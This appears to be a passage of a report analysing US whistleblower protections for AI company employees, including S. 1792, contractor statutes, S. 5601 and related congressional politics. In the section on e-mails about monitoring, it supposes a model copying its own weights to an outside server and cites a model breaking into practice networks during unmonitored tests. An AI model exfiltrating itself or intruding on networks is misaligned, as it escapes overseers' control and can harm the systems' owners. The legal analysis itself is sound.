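Anthropic had an intrusion much like Hacktron's. In late October, Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact information for some customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. In the reply Reuters printed, Anthropic did not address the claim about the Slack channels. Within days, OpenAI announced it had hired Cathedral to test its defences.

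## Federal law in the United States and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The two OpenAI employees who complained about unmonitored tests may have been protected by a federal statute as well as California's, because OpenAI also works for the Defense Department. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain dangers, even when those dangers break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the Senate, would extend similar protection to the whole AI industry and explicitly cover security weaknesses.

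### Staff of government contractors

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers Defense Department and NASA contractors, and section 4712 of title 41 covers contractors for most other agencies. Under both, an employee may report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may also report gross waste, gross mismanagement of a contract, or a violation of law related to a contract.

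Most frontier developers have had defence agreements. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). In May 2026 it agreed with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Oracle and the startup Reflection (Lau and Frame, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, was not among them. Meta is on neither list.

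An employee does not have to work on the contract to qualify, but it is less clear how closely the report must relate to it. Under the statutes, reported mismanagement or violations of law must relate to a federal contract, but a reported danger need not. Read literally, they protect a Google engineer who reports a danger in a consumer product. A company would answer that Congress was protecting federal spending and can't have meant to cover every safety complaint at every supplier. The employee has a stronger case if the government uses the model.

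Protection may also depend on the form of the agreement. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which is exempt from many procurement rules, and the company could argue that it is not a contract as the statute uses the term. Neither statute mentions national security, so someone warning about foreign spies would have to explain how a theft endangers public safety.

Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or someone at the company responsible for dealing with misconduct. A line manager might not qualify. Anyone who suffers retaliation must first complain to the agency's inspector general and can sue if the agency denies relief or takes more than 210 days. The statutes forbid waivers of these rights, but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) a federal appeals court sent a claim under the civilian statute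 to arbitration.

S. 5601, a bill from September 2026, would make it easier to connect weak security to a contract. According to The Vanguard USA, it would require AI suppliers with at least $100 million in defence contracts to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and to recertify this every 90 days. An engineer who knew that her company had certified access controls it did not have could then report a breach of a regulation, which she could not do today for the same security gap.

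### What S. 1792 would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 1792), would protect two kinds of report. One is a report of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, expressly including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging AI technology means a system that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time, so a leak of a much older model would not count.

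The other concerns an "AI violation", which can be either a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill requires no minimum number of casualties.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no revenue or computing threshold, so it would apply at a ten-person startup as well as at Google. Protection also wouldn't depend on job title, so a product engineer who happens to find a folder of readable model weights would have the same rights as the engineer who manages access.

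An outside consultant's protection under the bill depends on who pays her. If she is self-employed, the AI developer counts as her employer and may not punish her for reporting. If she works for a security firm, the firm is her employer, and the developer could argue that it is free to end the firm's contract because it pays the firm rather than her. Her warning to the developer's managers might also not count as an internal report, because the bill protects internal reports only when they are made within the reporter's own employer.

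The bill would protect people who report to a supervisor, or to anyone else at their employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the problem. It would also protect reports to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would therefore cover someone who speaks to a senator, whereas SB 53 leaves that unclear. The bill does not say that the agency must be American, so the San Francisco engineer who wrote to the EU's AI Office could argue that it covers her, although a court might well decide that it means only American agencies. The bill would not protect reports to newspapers or private evaluators.

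Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only to act in good faith. The bill's text is slightly stricter, because it requires a reasonable belief.

### From complaint to court

Under the proposed act, as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would also be the same.

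Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes the bill's six-year timeframe, but that applies to the lawsuit. A whistleblower must first file a complaint, under a procedure the bill borrows from a whistleblower statute for airline workers, which allows only 90 days. An engineer who spent four months looking for another job before seeing a lawyer might already have lost her claim.

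An advantage of the same borrowed procedure is that the department can order a company to reinstate an employee while the company is still contesting the finding. A foreign employee whose visa depends on the job might value this more than any jury award two years later.

An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity, which makes up about half of the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers. At that median, doubling a year's cash pay comes to roughly $480,000 to $620,000, while doubling both cash and equity comes to more than $1.1 million. If a court refused to double the equity, it could still award the equity's value as damages.

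No contract could waive these rights, and the bill expressly applies this rule to agreements that require arbitration first. Devin Kim, who wants a jury to hear his claim against xAI, could not be held to any such agreement he signed when he joined. But the bill only makes such terms unenforceable, whereas SB 53 forbids developers to adopt them and the SEC can fine a company merely for having them. Under S. 1792, a company could leave an intimidating clause in its exit papers without penalty, and people who didn't consult a lawyer might obey it.

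### The OpenAI memo and the e-mails about monitoring

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo closely fits the first kind of report. He warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's model weights at a time when GPT-4 was the state of the art. Under the proposed Act, he would not have had to name a law that OpenAI had broken. That requirement was the main weakness of his position in California.

His warning about algorithmic secrets is harder to fit under the bill. The bill covers emerging technology, which it defines as an artificial system, meaning software, a tool or something similar that runs on AI. A training method described in a forum post is not obviously a system. He could argue that whoever steals the method can build the system, or he could rely on the other definition and argue that OpenAI was failing to respond to a danger to national security. A court would then ask how specific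 the danger was.

The executives who saw the memo would have been proper recipients, and the directors most likely would have been too, since he could reasonably believe that they had the power to act. The warning he says he received from human resources might count as retaliation, but he would have had to complain about it within 90 days, and OpenAI dismissed him the following April. The document he sent to three outside researchers would have had no protection, so he would still have had to dispute whether the leak was the real reason for his dismissal.

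The later e-mails about monitoring would probably fall outside the first definition, because a test that nobody watches does not in itself allow a person to acquire the model. A model could conceivably copy its own weights to a server where somebody finds them, but the employees were not reported to have written about that.

They would have had to rely on the second definition, which covers a *failure to respond* to a danger. When an employee first tells executives that nobody is monitoring the tests, the executives may not yet have failed to respond to anything. Once they answer that the release schedule comes first, the failure is much easier to identify. A follow-up e-mail would therefore be safer for the employee to send than the first one, although companies ought to want the first one more. A court could avoid this result by treating the missing monitoring as a failure to respond to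 a danger the company already knew about.

The danger would also have to be substantial and specific, so a general remark that unmonitored tests are risky would be weak. An e-mail saying that this model had broken into practice networks in earlier tests, and that nobody would notice if it broke into a real one, would be much stronger.

### Objections and gaps

Companies have reason to object to the breadth of these definitions. "Any failure or lapse" that "could potentially" lead to a theft includes an unlocked laptop, and security teams routinely argue about such things. The bill's defenders can correctly answer that a complaint about a laptop matters in court only if the company then punishes the person for making it. But a company that dismisses an engineer who made such a complaint may still have to spend a year showing that the reason was poor work.

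Sayidali and colleagues respond to the charge of vagueness by saying that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades. Most experience with the phrase comes from the statute for civil servants, under which courts consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this statute protected a statement by the chief of the US Park Police that thin patrols on a parkway were leading to more accidents. But she could point to accidents that were already happening, while an AI researcher often has only test results and a forecast. The phrase's long use also doesn't clarify the word "appropriately", which leaves a jury to decide how an AI company should have responded to a danger that its own experts disagreed about.

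Trade secrets are a concern for both companies and employees. The bill protects reports only to a limited list of recipients, so it would not protect an engineer who gave a company's model weights to a rival. But it does not require officials or members of Congress to keep reports confidential, so secrecy is not guaranteed. Employees face a different risk, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention trade secrets. If an engineer sends a regulator technical details of a security weakness that breaks no law, the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover her. Her employer could argue that she misused a trade secret, so her act was not lawful and S. 1792 does not protect her. A sentence or two extending the immunity to everything the bill covers would close this gap.

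The bill also lets someone report an unfixed vulnerability to an agency without telling the company, whereas outside security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A waiting period would suit the ordinary case, in which a manager fixes the problem the same day, but it would be harmful where the manager has already refused. A confidential report to an agency also does not reveal the flaw to the public, as a blog post would. Congress might do better to give agencies a secure way to receive such reports, which the bill does not do.

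The bill also offers no financial awards to whistleblowers. According to Legal 500, a person could sometimes instead use the False Claims Act, which pays people who help the government recover money lost to fraud. This might suit an employee whose company lied to the Defense Department about its security, but it does not help one whose company has told the government nothing.

### Evidence from 30 earlier whistleblowers

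Whether the missing awards matter depends on what makes people come forward, and there is little evidence about that. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details. When the sources didn't include a detail, they gave a range.

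| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

Only four of the 30 in this table used a procedure that could have paid them, so the table is weak evidence that money is unimportant. Beri and Baker therefore base their recommendation of awards mostly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They suggest paying the same share of the penalty as the SEC does, or a larger share if the penalties are too small to compensate AI staff for the careers they risk. They admit that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's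 moral motives.

S. 1792 lets employees recover money for retaliation, but it creates no fine for leaving model weights exposed. Adding a clause that awards whistleblowers a percentage of penalties would therefore achieve little unless Congress also passed security rules with penalties attached.

The study also recommends that people be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online platform, and that the office receiving the reports protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers. All four whistleblowers who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often anonymity fails. The share who sought anonymity is probably low because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous enough to appear on the lists.

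In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people, and critics say it has too few staff to sort the tips. Beri and Baker also recommend an AI whistleblower office with enough staff to sort the tips it receives, advisers who could tell employees whether they have reasonable grounds to report, and visas for some foreign whistleblowers.

Every case in the sample ended in a successful report, so the study can't show how often whistleblowing works. It also can't show that awards or anonymity would produce more reports. The researchers looked at colleagues where they could, but they had no comparable group of people who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet. Even in a representative sample, if 17 of 30 people suffered retaliation, the low end of the study's range, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The latest case dates from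 2020, before AI companies paid the salaries and equity that now make leaving so expensive. The study is therefore more useful as a description of what well-known whistleblowers went through than as a forecast of what would happen to an engineer at OpenAI.

### The bill in Congress

The bill has had bipartisan support from the start. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons' office, announced a companion bill in the House from two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu.

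Later, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. They argued that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill still did not reach a vote.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although S. 1792 as introduced already covers independent contractors.

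In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The attempt failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, but Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz of Texas blocked an AI bill that week, but it was Mark Warner's bill on AI risk management. Senators of both parties were blocking each other's bills in the last days before the election. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) mentions the Kids Online Safety Act among those that met objections, so an objection to Grassley's request may have had little to do with whistleblowers.

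By 1 December the two chambers had not agreed on the final defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House, to add limits on selling AI chips to China. Nothing in their account suggests that the whistleblower amendment had similar backing.

### Rival bills and state law

Obernolte also co-wrote a much larger proposal that could weaken the state laws employees now use. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft included its own whistleblower protections, but it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years, with an option for Congress to renew it.

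Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft was later split into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the secretary of commerce could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

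According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, would probably survive because it does not govern how companies build models. It also protects reports of federal violations, so an employee could report a breach of the new federal duties much as they can now report a breach of a company's framework under SB 53. But if preemption removed SB 53's whistleblower chapter and Congress had not passed something like S. 1792, a California engineer outside government contracting might have no statutory protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

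President Trump has also tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider onerous and to consider withholding some grants from states that keep them. The order cannot repeal SB 53.

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, California could keep SB 53 wherever it was at least as strict. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

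S. 1792 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will have a new ally in the House, the newly elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, so Republican sponsors such as Grassley will still matter. Trump can also veto any bill that Congress passes.
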